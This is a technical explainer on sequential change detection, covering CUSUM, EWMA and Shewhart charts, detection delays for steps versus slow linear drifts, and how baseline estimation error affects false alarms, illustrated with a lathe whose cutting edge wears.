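# Detecting slow trends with sequential monitoring: control charts, change-point methods and trend tests

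## What a monitoring scheme does and how it is judged

Sequential monitoring is the branch of statistics that deals with detecting changes in a process while data from it are still arriving. A monitoring scheme combines each new measurement with the earlier ones by a fixed rule and raises an alarm when the result crosses a threshold. Factories have used such schemes for about a century to catch machines going out of adjustment, and *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) lists newer uses in power networks, epidemic detection and seismology. Most of the theory deals with abrupt changes, but many changes that people would like to catch early are gradual, such as a cutting tool wearing, a climate warming, or people losing influence over institutions as AI systems take on more of the decisions. The quantities that govern all these cases are easiest to define for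 an abrupt change.

Walter Shewhart drew the first control chart in 1924. It compares each measurement with fixed limits, without using earlier ones. E. S. Page published the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart in 1954. It adds up deviations beyond an allowance and restarts at zero whenever the sum would turn negative, so many small deviations in one direction can trigger an alarm. In 1959, S. W. Roberts introduced the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart, which tracks an average that gives older data less weight.

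### One lathe, three conditions

A lathe turns steel shafts to a diameter of 20.00 mm, and an inspector measures one shaft every hour. The readings scatter even when nothing is wrong. The usual size of that scatter is the noise standard deviation, σ, which is 0.01 mm for this lathe. The series is in control while the readings vary around 20.00 mm with only this noise, and about two thirds of the shafts then measure between 19.99 and 20.01 mm.

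Suppose a clamp slips at hour 500 and the average diameter jumps to 20.01 mm. This is a step change, in which the mean moves at once to a new constant level. Its size, δ, is 1 because the mean has moved by one σ. A single reading is weak evidence of the change, because about one shaft in six measured 20.01 mm or more before the slip, and one in two does afterwards.

Suppose instead the clamp holds, but the cutting edge starts to wear at hour 500, so that each shaft comes out on average 0.0001 mm thicker than the last. The drift rate, β, is 0.01σ per observation. A day later the mean has moved by about a quarter of σ, too small a change to see among the ordinary scatter. At hour 600 the mean reaches the 20.01 mm that the slipped clamp produced immediately, and it keeps rising.

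In both examples, the change point is hour 500, when the series stops being in control. The inspector does not know the change point, the true in-control level or σ. She estimates the level and σ from a baseline, a stretch of past readings taken while the lathe seemed to run well. Stating shifts in units of σ lets us apply the same results to very different series. For example, if a monthly survey share has a noise standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, a step of δ = 1 is a move of 1.5 points, and the same calculations apply as for the lathe.

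### False alarms and delay

The inspector could raise an alarm whenever a reading falls more than 3σ from 20.00 mm. With normally distributed noise, 0.27% of in-control readings fall that far out, or about one in 370. That would be a strict significance level for a single test, where researchers commonly accept 5%. But the inspector tests again every hour. Over 1,000 hours, about six weeks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 93%, and it approaches certainty the longer she continues. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (Song, 2026) gives the general result that a sequence of tests that each signal with probability 1/γ takes γ observations on average to signal, and eventually signals with probability one.

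Statisticians therefore judge a scheme with no end date by its average run length (ARL), the mean number of observations until an alarm, instead of by a significance level. The ARL when nothing has changed is the false-alarm interval, γ. For the 3σ rule it is 370 hours, or a little over two weeks. Some authors quote the reciprocal, 1/γ, as the false-alarm rate.

A false alarm can come well before the average time to one, which is easily mistaken for a guaranteed period without alarms. According to Xie and colleagues, the time to a false alarm roughly follows an exponential distribution, so it varies widely from run to run. With γ = 1,000, about one run in ten produces a false alarm within the first 100 observations and half do so within 700, while more than a third pass 1,000 without any. An analyst who needs assurance over a particular period can limit the probability of a false alarm within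 that period, or over the whole life of the stream. Song treats these as separate criteria from the ARL.

The detection delay is the time from the change point to the alarm. A lower threshold shortens the delay but causes more false alarms. The wish to detect quickly makes one "trigger-happy", in the words of *On Optimality Properties of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2007). Xie and colleagues show the trade-off on simulated data in which the mean rises by only 0.1σ at observation 500, too little to see in a plot of the readings. A CUSUM with a threshold of 2 raised the alarm 60 observations after the change. A threshold of 1 would have detected the change much sooner, but it would also have produced a false alarm at observation 112.

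### How much evidence one observation gives

The shortest possible delay depends on how well a single observation distinguishes the changed state from the unchanged one. The likelihood ratio of a reading is its probability after the change divided by its probability before the change. The natural logarithm of this ratio is a convenient measure of evidence because the logarithms for independent readings add up.

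For normal noise and a step of size δ, a reading x standard deviations above the old level adds δx − δ²/2 to the running total of evidence for a change. With the slipped clamp (δ = 1), a shaft of 20.01 mm adds 0.5, a shaft of 20.00 mm subtracts 0.5, and a shaft of 20.005 mm leaves the total unchanged. After the change, x averages δ, so the average contribution per observation is δ² − δ²/2 = δ²/2, which is the Kullback-Leibler information. Before the change, the average contribution is −δ²/2, so the total tends to fall while the lathe is in control and rise once the clamp has slipped.

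The evidence per observation is proportional to the square of the step size, so small changes produce little of it. A step of 1σ yields 0.5 per observation and a step of 0.25σ yields 0.031. Sixteen observations after the smaller step therefore provide as much evidence as one after the larger.

### The classical trade-off for a step

Dividing the evidence required by the evidence that arrives per observation gives the classical approximation for the delay after a step:

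delay ≈ ln γ / (δ²/2) = 2 ln γ / δ²

The numerator comes from the limit on false alarms. For any one assumed start time, the probability that noise alone lifts the likelihood ratio to a level A is at most 1/A. Setting A to γ, or ln γ on the logarithmic scale, keeps false alarms at least about γ observations apart on average. After a change, the total climbs towards that threshold at δ²/2 per observation. Xie and colleagues also give the corresponding lower bound. As γ grows, no scheme can bring its worst-case average delay below ln γ/(δ²/2) by more than a vanishing fraction.

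With γ = 1,000, ln γ is 6.9. The formula then gives about 14 observations for a step of 1σ and about 221 for a step of 0.25σ, which at the lathe means fourteen hours and nine days. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 5 observations in the first case and 74 in the second, so the delay depends much more on the size of the shift than on the false alarm rate.

The formula is only the leading term for very large γ, however, and for small steps it can be badly wrong. Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2009), in *Numerical Comparison of CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, solved numerically for the worst-case average delay of a CUSUM designed for exactly the step that occurs. Their results for γ = 1,000 stand here beside the formula:

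| Step size δ (in σ) | 2 ln γ / δ² | Computed delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8 | 10.3 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 30.6 |
| 0.1 | 1,382 | 243 |
| 0.01 | 138,155 | 819 |

The discrepancy comes from the threshold. When the step is small, each observation changes the total very little, and noise seldom carries it far within 1,000 observations, so a much lower threshold keeps false alarms just as rare. For the 0.1σ step, Moustakides and colleagues needed a threshold of only about 2.0 on the logarithmic scale, compared with 6.9 in the formula.

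An approximation by the statistician David Siegmund, which they call fairly accurate for small shifts, allows for this. If y solves (eʸ − y − 1)/(δ²/2) = γ, the approximate delay is (e⁻ʸ + y − 1)/(δ²/2). This reproduces the 243 in the table and gives about 83 observations for the step of 0.25σ, so the classical formula's 221 is too high by a factor of more than two and a half.

A detection delay means little unless it is compared with the false-alarm interval, as in the last row of the table. The delay of 819 observations is far shorter than 138,155, but a scheme with γ = 1,000 raises an alarm after 1,000 observations on average even when nothing has changed. A change of 0.01σ brings the alarm forward by less than a fifth, so an analyst who sees the alarm learns almost nothing from it.

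The alarm after 60 observations in the simulated example was lucky. The example's threshold of 2 corresponds to a false-alarm interval of roughly 1,000, for which the table gives a worst-case average delay of about 243 observations after a 0.1σ step.

### Worst cases, and what CUSUM achieves

The delay depends partly on the measurements just before the change. If the last few shafts before the clamp slips happen to be thick, the CUSUM is already partway to its threshold and the alarm comes sooner. If they happen to be thin, the CUSUM is at zero and the alarm takes longer. The delay can also depend on when the change happens, and Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) explain in *Beyond boundaries* that no scheme minimises it for every possible change point at once. Theorists therefore compare schemes by their worst-case delay, which has two standard definitions.

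In *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, Lorden (1971) judged a scheme by its average delay in detecting a change, using the change point and earlier readings that make this delay longest. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) calls this measure "worst-worst-case". In *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution*, Pollak (1985) also used the worst change point but averaged over the earlier readings, counting only histories in which no alarm had sounded before the change.

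Lorden's worst-case delay is never smaller than Pollak's, and Xie and colleagues call it pessimistic. For CUSUM the two are equal, because the worst case for both is a change at the start of monitoring, when the sum is at zero.

Lorden proved that CUSUM is optimal by his criterion in the limit of very rare false alarms. In *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, Moustakides (1986) proved that, for every γ, no scheme with a false-alarm interval of at least γ has a smaller worst-case delay, in Lorden's sense, than CUSUM with an interval of γ. This exact result is a major reason for CUSUM's standing.

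That result holds for only one criterion. An analyst may care more about a change that arrives long after monitoring began, when the scheme has already raised several false alarms and restarted after each. The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure is the best choice for that situation. It sums the likelihood ratios over all possible start times, whereas CUSUM uses only the largest. With γ = 1,000 and a step of 0.1σ, Moustakides and colleagues found an average delay to such a distant change of 194 observations for Shiryaev-Roberts and 206 for CUSUM. The worst-case delay was 299 observations for Shiryaev-Roberts and 243 for CUSUM. For a step of 1σ, the two procedures differ by less than one observation on either measure, so the choice of criterion matters mainly when the shift is small.

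The more serious restriction is that the theorem assumes independent readings, an abrupt and permanent change, and known distributions before and after it. For the lathe, this means knowing δ in advance, because δ determines the allowance, k, which the analyst subtracts from every deviation. *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lecture slides (Bourazas, 2026), gives the standard rule, k = δ/2, and notes that a small k suits small shifts but reacts slowly to large ones, while a large k does the reverse. A common default is k = 0.5, for a shift of 1σ. If the inspector uses that default and the clamp slips by only 0.25σ, her chart is optimal for a shift four times as large as the one that occurred.

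The theorem fits the worn cutting edge even less well. The mean keeps drifting, through 0.1σ, 0.25σ and 1σ, so no single δ is right for the design. Each observation provides almost no evidence at first and more as the drift proceeds, and the detection delay follows a different law from the one for a step.

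## How quickly a slow trend can be detected at all

After a step, every observation adds the same evidence on average, so the delay is the total evidence needed divided by the average evidence per observation. Under a drift, later observations add more evidence than earlier ones, so one has to add up their contributions until they reach the total needed.

Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, proved that this sum sets a limit for every scheme. Write g(n) for the total Kullback-Leibler information from the first n observations after the change point. After a step, g(n) = nδ²/2, which grows in a straight line. Under a drift, g(n) curves upwards. The best possible delay is, to a first approximation, the n at which

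g(n) = ln γ

For a step change, this n reduces to the classical formula. As γ grows, no scheme's worst-case average delay, by either Lorden's or Pollak's definition, can fall below n by more than a fraction that shrinks to zero. The theorem assumes independent readings and a known in-control distribution. Liang and colleagues also showed that a CUSUM restricted to a window of recent observations attains this limit.

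Yakir, Krieger and Pollak had already proved the bound in *Detecting a Change in Regression* (1999) for normal readings with a changing mean, provided that the information grows roughly as a power of n. The power is 1 for a step and 3 for a linear drift. In *Surveillance of a simple linear regression* (2003), the same three statisticians still found "virtually no literature" on detecting a gradual change as the data come in.

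### Where the limit comes from

Suppose a scheme for the lathe raises a false alarm every 1,000 hours on average. There must then be some 50-hour stretch in which its chance of a false alarm, given none earlier, is below 50 in 1,000, or 5%, because otherwise false alarms would come more often. Suppose the wear starts at the beginning of that stretch. The same readings trigger an alarm with or without wear, but wear makes them more probable by a factor equal to their likelihood ratio. Raising a 5% chance to near certainty takes a likelihood ratio of about 20, which is 3.0 on the natural log scale. No scheme with this false alarm rate can detect the wear reliably until the evidence is about that strong.

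By the same reasoning, detection within n observations requires evidence of about ln(γ/n). The theorem uses ln γ instead, which is accurate only when ln n is negligible compared with ln γ. Liang and colleagues therefore require the logarithm of the predicted delay to become negligible compared with ln γ as γ grows. A linear drift easily satisfies this condition, but at γ = 1,000, ln n is still a large part of ln γ, which makes the formula's predictions less accurate.

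### The cube-root law for a linear drift

Let the mean of the i-th observation after the change point be βi, in units of σ. The delay then follows in four lines.

1. Observation i has a shift of βi, so its average evidence is (βi)²/2.
2. The total after n observations is g(n) = (β²/2)(1² + 2² + … + n²).
3. The sum of the first n squares is n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/6, or about n³/3, so g(n) ≈ β²n³/6.
4. Setting β²n³/6 equal to ln γ gives n ≈ (6 ln γ/β²)^(1/3).

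For the worn cutting edge, with β = 0.01 and γ = 1,000, this comes to 75 hours, by which time the mean has moved 0.75σ. Halfway through the wait, the inspector has an eighth of the evidence she needs, and half of that evidence comes in the last fifth of the time. By the classical formula, a sudden step of 0.75σ would have taken 25 hours to detect.

At the alarm, the mean has reached a level of β times the delay, or (6β ln γ)^(1/3). The accumulated deviation, which is the sum of all the shifts up to the alarm, is about βn²/2, or (6 ln γ)^(2/3)/(2β^(1/3)). The figures below are calculated from these formulas for γ = 1,000, not measured.

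| Drift rate β (σ per observation) | Predicted delay (observations) | Level at the alarm (σ) | Accumulated deviation (σ × observations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 | 1.61 | 13 |
| 0.01 | 75 | 0.75 | 28 |
| 0.001 | 346 | 0.35 | 60 |

The delay grows as β^(−2/3), so a drift ten times slower takes 4.6 times as long to detect. Because the delay grows by less than a factor of ten, the mean has moved less by the time the alarm comes. This helps if the harm depends on how far the mean has moved. If shafts stop fitting their bearings once the mean has moved 1σ, the inspector catches the two slower drifts in time but not the fastest.

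When harm adds up over time, a slower drift does more of it before the alarm. The accumulated deviation scales as β^(−1/3), so it grows by a factor of 2.2 for each tenfold reduction in the drift rate β. If the harm is wasted steel, the slowest drift in the table wastes more than four times as much before the alarm as the fastest.

Reducing false alarms lengthens the detection delay less under a drift than after a step. After a step, the delay is proportional to ln γ, so raising γ from 100 to 1,000 lengthens it by 50%. Under a linear drift, the delay is proportional to the cube root of ln γ, and the same change lengthens it by 14%. Under a drift, evidence is accumulating quickly by the time of the alarm, so a somewhat higher threshold takes only a little longer to reach.

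Liang and colleagues found that when the mean grows exponentially, the delay grows only as the logarithm of ln γ, so raising γ adds very little delay. At a growth rate of 0.4 per observation, which they used in simulations, raising γ from 100 to 1,000 adds about half an observation to the delay by their formula.

Better measurement also shortens the delay less than proportionally. If the inspector halves the noise, β doubles in units of σ and the delay falls by 37%. If she measures eight shafts an hour instead of one, the drift per reading is an eighth of what it was and she needs four times as many readings, which she collects in half the time. This assumes that the noise is independent between successive readings, which is less plausible the closer together they are.

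### Why real charts beat the formula

*Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts under drift*, Knoth's manual page for a program that calculates detection delays, reproduces results from *Comparisons of control schemes for monitoring the means of processes* (Zou, Liu and Wang, 2009). One CUSUM chart in that paper has a false-alarm interval of about 1,730 observations and takes an average of 56.9 observations to detect a drift of β = 0.01. The cube-root formula gives 76.5, which is about a third too high.

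An ordinary chart can beat the limit in this way because the limit holds only as γ tends to infinity. As with small steps, a threshold well below ln γ, which is 7.46 here, is enough. The chart's allowance of 0.25σ suits a step of 0.5σ, so its threshold of 9.66σ corresponds to 4.83 on the logarithmic scale. Noise also helps because the sum cannot fall below zero and chance usually leaves it somewhat above. For the first 25 observations the mean is still below the allowance, so the drift does not yet push the sum upwards, but when the climb begins it usually starts from above zero.

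A rough correction is to put back the term that the theorem drops and solve

β²n³/6 = ln(γ/n)

No theorem shows that this correction is exact, but it agrees well with the published values. It gives 59 observations, compared with 56.9 in Zou, Liu and Wang. For β = 0.001 it gives 230, compared with their 231 and the cube-root formula's 355. With γ = 1,000, the correction reduces the three delays in the table from 16, 75 and 346 observations to about 14, 56 and 211. The cube-root formula's error is therefore largest for the slowest drifts.

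With the correction, making false alarms rarer also lengthens the delay by a larger percentage. For β = 0.01, raising γ from 100 to 1,000 lengthens the corrected delay from about 39 observations to 56, or by 45% instead of 14%. By Siegmund's approximation, the same change lengthens the delay after a step of 0.25σ from about 30 observations to 83. So at practical values of γ, the percentage increase is still much smaller for a drift than for a small step, but the 14% figure holds only when false alarms are extremely rare.

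### Drifts too slow to detect

As β falls, the predicted delay grows until it equals the false-alarm interval. An alarm that takes this long is no evidence of a drift. Setting (6 ln γ/β²)^(1/3) equal to γ gives the drift rate at which this happens:

β = √(6 ln γ/γ³)

By this arithmetic, the limit is 0.0053 for γ = 100, 0.00055 for γ = 500 and 0.0002 for γ = 1,000. The monthly survey share has noise of 1.5 percentage points, so an analyst who accepts a false alarm every 100 months cannot expect to detect a drift slower than about a tenth of a point per year. A drift at that rate adds up to about one point over a decade, which may well matter.

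Real charts respond sooner than the formula predicts, so the limit is not sharp. Knoth also reproduces a calculation by F. F. Gan for a chart whose false-alarm interval is about 740 observations by Siegmund's approximation. At β = 0.0001, a third of the limit for that interval, the chart still alarms after 475 observations on average. But nearly half of such charts would have raised a false alarm by then with no drift at all.

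An analyst can detect slower drifts by accepting fewer false alarms. Raising γ from 100 to 1,000 makes the slowest detectable drift about 26 times slower. Detecting a drift near this new limit takes hundreds of observations, which means decades for a monthly series.

These comparisons use the average run length to summarize false alarms. Liang and colleagues warn that this summary is good only if the time to a false alarm is roughly geometric, meaning that the chance of an alarm is about the same at every observation. They confirmed by simulation that the time is roughly geometric for an exponentially growing mean, but it need not be for dependent data. An analyst with a fixed end date can limit false alarms in a different way. Huang and Veeravalli (2025), in *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability*, fix the probability of any false alarm before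 the end and the probability that the delay exceeds a given length, then derive a lower bound on that length.

Detection takes longer when the in-control state is uncertain. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, derived a bound for the case in which the analyst knows only a set of possible in-control distributions. The bound depends on the information against the distribution in that set that is hardest to distinguish from the changed state. If the inspector knows the old level only to within 0.1σ, a step of 0.25σ may be only as detectable as one of 0.15σ, which increases the classical delay by a factor of 2.8.

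Yakir and colleagues point out that if the in-control series may have an unknown slope, no method can distinguish an unchanged series from one whose slope changed at the very start. Their procedure for this case reaches the limit on detection speed only if the change comes after a long enough stretch of in-control data.

### Changes that level off

Few drifts continue forever. Suppose the mean rises at rate β until it reaches a plateau of Δ and then stays there. If Δ is above the level at which the alarm would come anyway, the plateau makes no difference. Otherwise the information grows as n³ during the rise and in a straight line afterwards. Adding the two parts and solving for the delay gives

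delay ≈ 2 ln γ/Δ² + (2/3)(Δ/β)

This is the classical delay for a step of size Δ plus two thirds of the time the rise takes. With γ = 1,000 and β = 0.01, a plateau of 0.5σ lengthens the predicted delay from 75 observations to 89. A plateau of 0.25σ lengthens it to 238, and only 17 of those observations come from the gradual start. When a slow change stops early, most of the delay is due to its small final size, so a chart designed for a small step is nearly as good as one designed for a drift. These predictions again use only the leading term, and the one for the lower plateau is far too high, as it was for a step of that size.

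In *Quickest Change Detection under Transient Dynamics* (2017), Zou, Fellouris and Veeravalli treat a more general case, in which the process passes through several intermediate phases before settling in its final state. Their example is a power system after a line outage. The analyst knows the distribution in each phase but not how long each will last. They derive the corresponding limit and a version of CUSUM that attains it when the phases are long and false alarms are rare. An analyst could approximate a gradual rise as a series of such phases, but would have to choose the level of each one in advance.

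Often nobody knows the shape of the path. Hou, Oleyaeimotlagh and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Quickest Change Detection in Non-Stationary Processes*, design the scheme for the least favourable path, which is the hardest to detect of those considered possible. If the readings are normally distributed and drift upwards at a rate of β or faster, that path is a drift at exactly β. The inspector then only has to choose the slowest drift she wants to catch, but the scheme detects faster drifts somewhat later than one designed for them would.

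### Changes that fade

Some changes undo themselves. Suppose the clamp slips by 1σ and then gradually works its way back, so that the shift at the i-th observation is i^(−a). Liang and colleagues studied this form for a between 0 and 0.5. The larger a is, the faster the shift fades and the more slowly information accumulates. Adding up i^(−2a)/2 for γ = 1,000 gives the following:

| Exponent a | Shift left at observation 100 (σ) | Observations until g(n) reaches ln γ |
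|---|---|---|
| 0 (a lasting step) | 1 | 14 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 38 |
| 0.35 | 0.20 | about 210 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | about 560,000 |
| 0.6 | 0.06 | never |

The theory breaks down at the jump between a = 0.35 and a = 0.5. At a = 0.5, observation i adds 1/(2i) to the total information, which grows only as half the logarithm of n. The predicted delay then grows as γ², faster than the false-alarm interval. A larger initial shift would lower the power of γ, but the growth condition would still fail, as it does whenever information grows only like log n. If the shift fades any faster, the total information is finite. For a = 0.6 it never exceeds 2.8, well below the required 6.9.

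The average delay describes such cases poorly because it mixes short delays with very long ones. For a = 0.5, the first 100 observations supply evidence of about 2.6, enough for a fair chance of an early alarm at γ = 1,000. A chart that misses the change during this period will probably not alarm until its next false alarm.

*Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points* (2021) recommends measuring success in detecting changes that disappear by the probability of an alarm within a fixed interval. Tajer and Heydari (2026), in *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection*, apply this idea to temporary changes that may recur, and count an alarm as a success only if it comes within a set number of observations after a change begins. If that number is one, the best rule is Shewhart's chart. With a longer window, the best rule combines the evidence from the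 last few readings and uses a threshold that depends on those readings. A fixed threshold does about as well once the window is much longer than the classical detection delay for a step change, which is ln γ divided by the information per observation.

A drift that reverses provides even less evidence, because it is weakest at both ends. If the lathe drifts upwards at β = 0.01 for 30 hours and returns at the same rate, the full 60 hours yield evidence of about 0.9. With γ = 1,000 and 60 hours to raise the alarm, reliable detection requires about ln(1,000/60), or 2.8, so the inspector will usually miss the drift.

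Epidemic waves also rise and subside, but they rise fast. Liang and colleagues monitored daily COVID-19 cases in three American counties and cities from mid-June 2021, with a false-alarm interval of 1,000 days. Their model includes the wave's decline, so it violates the growth condition. They argued that this does not matter as long as the alarm comes during the rise, when it is still useful. Their statistic crossed the threshold in all three places around late July. The method therefore responded to real waves, but its delay cannot be compared with the limit because nobody knows exactly when each wave began.

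## Setting the baseline and the false-alarm rate

The delays calculated so far take the lathe's in-control level, σ and γ as given, but the inspector has to estimate the first two and choose γ before she runs the chart. When the change is slow, the baseline is harder to set than γ, because the baseline data may already contain some of the drift.

### How estimation error causes false alarms

The inspector estimates the level by averaging m baseline readings. If the readings are independent, the average is typically off by σ/√m, which is 0.14σ for 50 readings. She can estimate σ by taking the standard deviation of the baseline readings, or by averaging the absolute differences between successive readings and dividing by 1.128. With 50 readings, the standard deviation is typically off by about 10% and the estimate from successive differences by about 13%. Slow drift barely affects the successive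 differences, but a drift of 2σ over the baseline inflates the standard deviation by 15%. The estimate from successive differences is biased if each noise value is correlated with the one before it.

An error in the estimated level affects every later comparison. If the estimate is 0.14σ too low, every reading looks 0.14σ too high, and a CUSUM adds up this error as it would a real shift. The figures below, calculated with Siegmund's approximation, are for one-sided CUSUM charts whose false-alarm interval would be 1,000 if the level were exactly right.

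| Step the chart is designed for | Interval if the level is 0.14σ too low | Interval if the level is 0.14σ too high |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25σ | 180 | 14,000 |
| 0.5σ | 220 | 6,700 |
| 1σ | 320 | 3,600 |

Errors in estimating the baseline have a greater effect on more sensitive charts. An estimate that is too high makes false alarms rare but delays the chart's response to a real rise. Jones reported in *Performance Analysis of Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts When Parameters Are Estimated* that estimation can make false alarms more frequent and reduce the sensitivity of EWMA charts.

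Errors in σ matter most for Shewhart's chart. If the inspector underestimates σ by 10%, her 3σ limits are actually at 2.7σ, and the false-alarm interval falls from 370 readings to 144. Zwetsloot and Woodall (2017), in *A head-to-head comparative study of the conditional performance of control charts*, simulated 50,000 baselines of each of several sizes for charts with a nominal interval of 200. When each baseline had 50 single readings, the standard deviation of the Shewhart chart's actual interval across baselines was 1,362. The intervals of the CUSUM and EWMA charts varied less. Errors in the estimated level shortened those intervals but had almost no effect on the Shewhart chart's.

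### How long the baseline should be

The traditional advice for factories is to collect 20 to 40 subgroups of about five measurements each. *On the Design of Control Charts with Guaranteed Conditional Performance* (Does, Goedhart and Woodall, 2020) reports that C. P. Quesenberry raised this in 1993 to about 300 single readings, or 400/(n − 1) subgroups of n measurements. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) treats the 400/(n − 1) formula as speculative. Quesenberry also considered only performance averaged over all possible baselines, but an analyst has just one baseline.

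Diko, Chakraborti and Does (2019), in *Guaranteed in-control performance of the EWMA chart for monitoring the mean*, calculated how much error in a single baseline can shorten the average interval between false alarms. An EWMA chart gives the newest reading a weight λ, and a small λ makes the chart sensitive to small shifts. With λ = 0.1, a nominal interval of 500 and a baseline of 30 subgroups of five, one chart in twenty has an actual interval of 50 or less. With 1,000 subgroups, one chart in twenty has an actual interval of 381 or less.

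They compared their recommended baselines with earlier ones by Jones and by N. A. Saleh, each with co-authors. The table gives the baselines in subgroups of five, for a nominal interval of 200. An EWMA chart with λ = 1 is a Shewhart chart.

| Requirement | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable performance on average (Jones) | 400 | 100 |
| Little variation between baselines (Saleh) | 600 | 1,000 |
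| 90% chance of an interval of at least 160 | 900 | 370 |
| 95% chance of an interval of at least 180 | 6,000 | 2,500 |
| 90% chance of an interval of at least 200 | over 10,000 | over 10,000 |

Saleh's team concluded that charts with a large λ need longer baselines, and the other two teams concluded the opposite because they used a different criterion. Under a measure of variation, both very long and very short intervals between false alarms count against a chart, and the Shewhart chart produces many very long ones. An analyst worried about false alarms cares only about the short intervals, and by that criterion a chart sensitive to small shifts needs the longer baseline.

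No baseline can meet the last requirement in the table if the analyst treats the estimates as exact, because roughly half of all estimates err on the side that shortens the interval. The alternative is to raise the threshold. Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, found substantial effects on a CUSUM even with 1,000 baseline readings and proposed a way to calculate the necessary increase:

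1. Treat the estimated level and σ as the truth, and generate many artificial baselines of the same length as the real one.
2. Estimate the level and σ from each artificial baseline, and calculate the threshold that these estimates suggest.
3. Compare it with the threshold that the chart would actually need, which is known because the "truth" is known.
4. Raise the real threshold by the shortfall that only one artificial baseline in ten exceeds.

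About 90% of analysts who do this will have a false-alarm interval at least as long as they wanted. Diko and colleagues provide the same guarantee with less computation when the noise is normally distributed, and they publish tables of the adjusted limits.

Adjusting the limits slows detection, especially of small shifts. Diko and colleagues calculated the delays for λ = 0.1, a baseline of 50 subgroups and a nominal interval of 200. The adjustment raised the median delay after a step of 0.25σ from 66 observations to 198, and after a step of 1σ from 11 to 15, where σ is the noise in a subgroup average. The unadjusted chart's delay of 66 is less impressive than it looks, because its median false-alarm interval was only 133.

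### Drift inside the baseline

All these studies assume that the baseline is in control. To see the effect of a short baseline, or one in which the drift has already begun, we can calculate how much evidence of drift remains when the level must be estimated from the data. Suppose m in-control readings are followed by n readings that drift at rate β.

1. If the level is known, the evidence is half the sum of the squared shifts, or about β²n³/6.
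2. If the level is unknown, adding a constant to every reading changes nothing that the analyst can observe. Only the variation of the shifts around their own average counts as evidence.
3. The shifts add up to about βn²/2. Spread over all m + n readings, their average removes (βn²/2)²/(m + n) from the sum of squares.
4. Half of what remains is β²n³/2 × [1/3 − n/(4(m + n))].

With a very long baseline, the bracketed term is 1/3 and the formula returns to β²n³/6. If the baseline is three times as long as the drift, 81% of the evidence remains, and detection takes 7% longer by the cube-root law for the delay under a linear drift. If the baseline is only as long as the drift, 62.5% remains and detection takes 17% longer.

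With no clean baseline, m is zero and the bracket is 1/12, so a quarter of the evidence remains. Detection then takes about 1.6 times as long (the cube root of 4), counted from the start of the record. At β = 0.01 and γ = 1,000, the rough correction for practical values of γ gives 84 observations instead of 56. The inspector can therefore still detect wear that began before her first measurement, provided she knows σ, uses a method that fits a slope, and is sure that measurements from a lathe in good order have no slope.

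These figures suggest that a few hundred baseline readings are enough for a drift that takes 50 or 100 observations to detect. Diko and colleagues recommend thousands of subgroups, but their recommendation applies to an analyst who ignores the baseline's uncertainty when setting the threshold. The formula measures the evidence available to an analyst who accounts for that uncertainty.

A short baseline limits detection more when the change levels off. After a lasting step of δ standard deviations, the evidence from m baseline readings and n readings since the step is δ²/2 × mn/(m + n), which never exceeds δ²m/2 however long monitoring continues. With 50 baseline readings and a step of 0.25σ, this limit is 1.6, about half of what the inspector needed for reliable detection within 50 hours.

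### Why comparing levels does worse

Most charts compare recent readings with a baseline average instead of fitting a slope, so they ignore the rise within the baseline. Suppose the drift runs through the whole record of n readings. The averages of the first and second halves differ by βn/2, with a standard error of 2σ/√n. This gives evidence of β²n³/32, three quarters of the β²n³/24 that a fitted slope provides. An even split is the best case, and if the baseline is only the first tenth of the record, the comparison provides 27% of the slope's evidence and detection takes about 55% longer than with a fitted slope.

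The alarm is also easy to misread. Suppose the edge wears at β = 0.01 throughout a 50-hour baseline. The level the inspector takes as in control is then 0.25σ above the starting level, and the first shafts she monitors are already 0.25σ above that reference. If the chart soon alarms, she may conclude that something happened when monitoring began. If the wear stopped just before monitoring began, the chart would show readings 0.5σ above the starting level as a shift of only 0.25σ.

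Checking the baseline for a slope is sensible but catches only fairly fast drifts. The standard error of a slope fitted to m readings is about σ√(12/m³). For 50 readings this is 0.0098σ per reading, so a drift of 0.01σ per reading is only about one standard error and will usually go unnoticed. For 100 readings the same drift is almost three standard errors. A longer baseline makes drift easier to find, but it also increases the bias that drift causes in the average. For a drift of 0.01σ per reading, this bias exceeds the random error in the average once the baseline is longer than about 34 readings.

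### Charts that update their own reference

Self-starting charts don't need a long baseline because they update their estimates with every reading. *CUSUM Average Run Length* (Lombard and Hawkins, 2019) describes a version that subtracts the average of all earlier readings from the new one and divides the difference by the standard deviation of those earlier readings. The chart then converts the result into a value that has an exact standard normal distribution while the process is in control. These values are independent, so an ordinary CUSUM can use them with its usual threshold. Monitoring can begin after three readings.

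M. J. Keefe and colleagues objected in 2015 that the early readings still matter, because the interval between false alarms varies widely among analysts who start with different data. Lombard and Hawkins replied that this is true only if an analyst reuses the same early readings after every alarm. The method requires fresh readings at each restart, which makes the average interval exactly the intended length. Their argument is sound for independent, normally distributed readings from an in-control process. Under a slow drift, however, the requirement for fresh readings is a serious weakness, because each restart discards the old reference and takes the drifted level as the new baseline.

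Even without a restart, the drift affects the reference. If it has been present since the first reading, the running average rises half as fast as the mean, so the chart shows only half of the shift. The estimate of σ also grows, because the drift spreads out the past readings. The average deviation on the chart therefore never exceeds √3, or about 1.7, estimated standard deviations, however far the mean moves.

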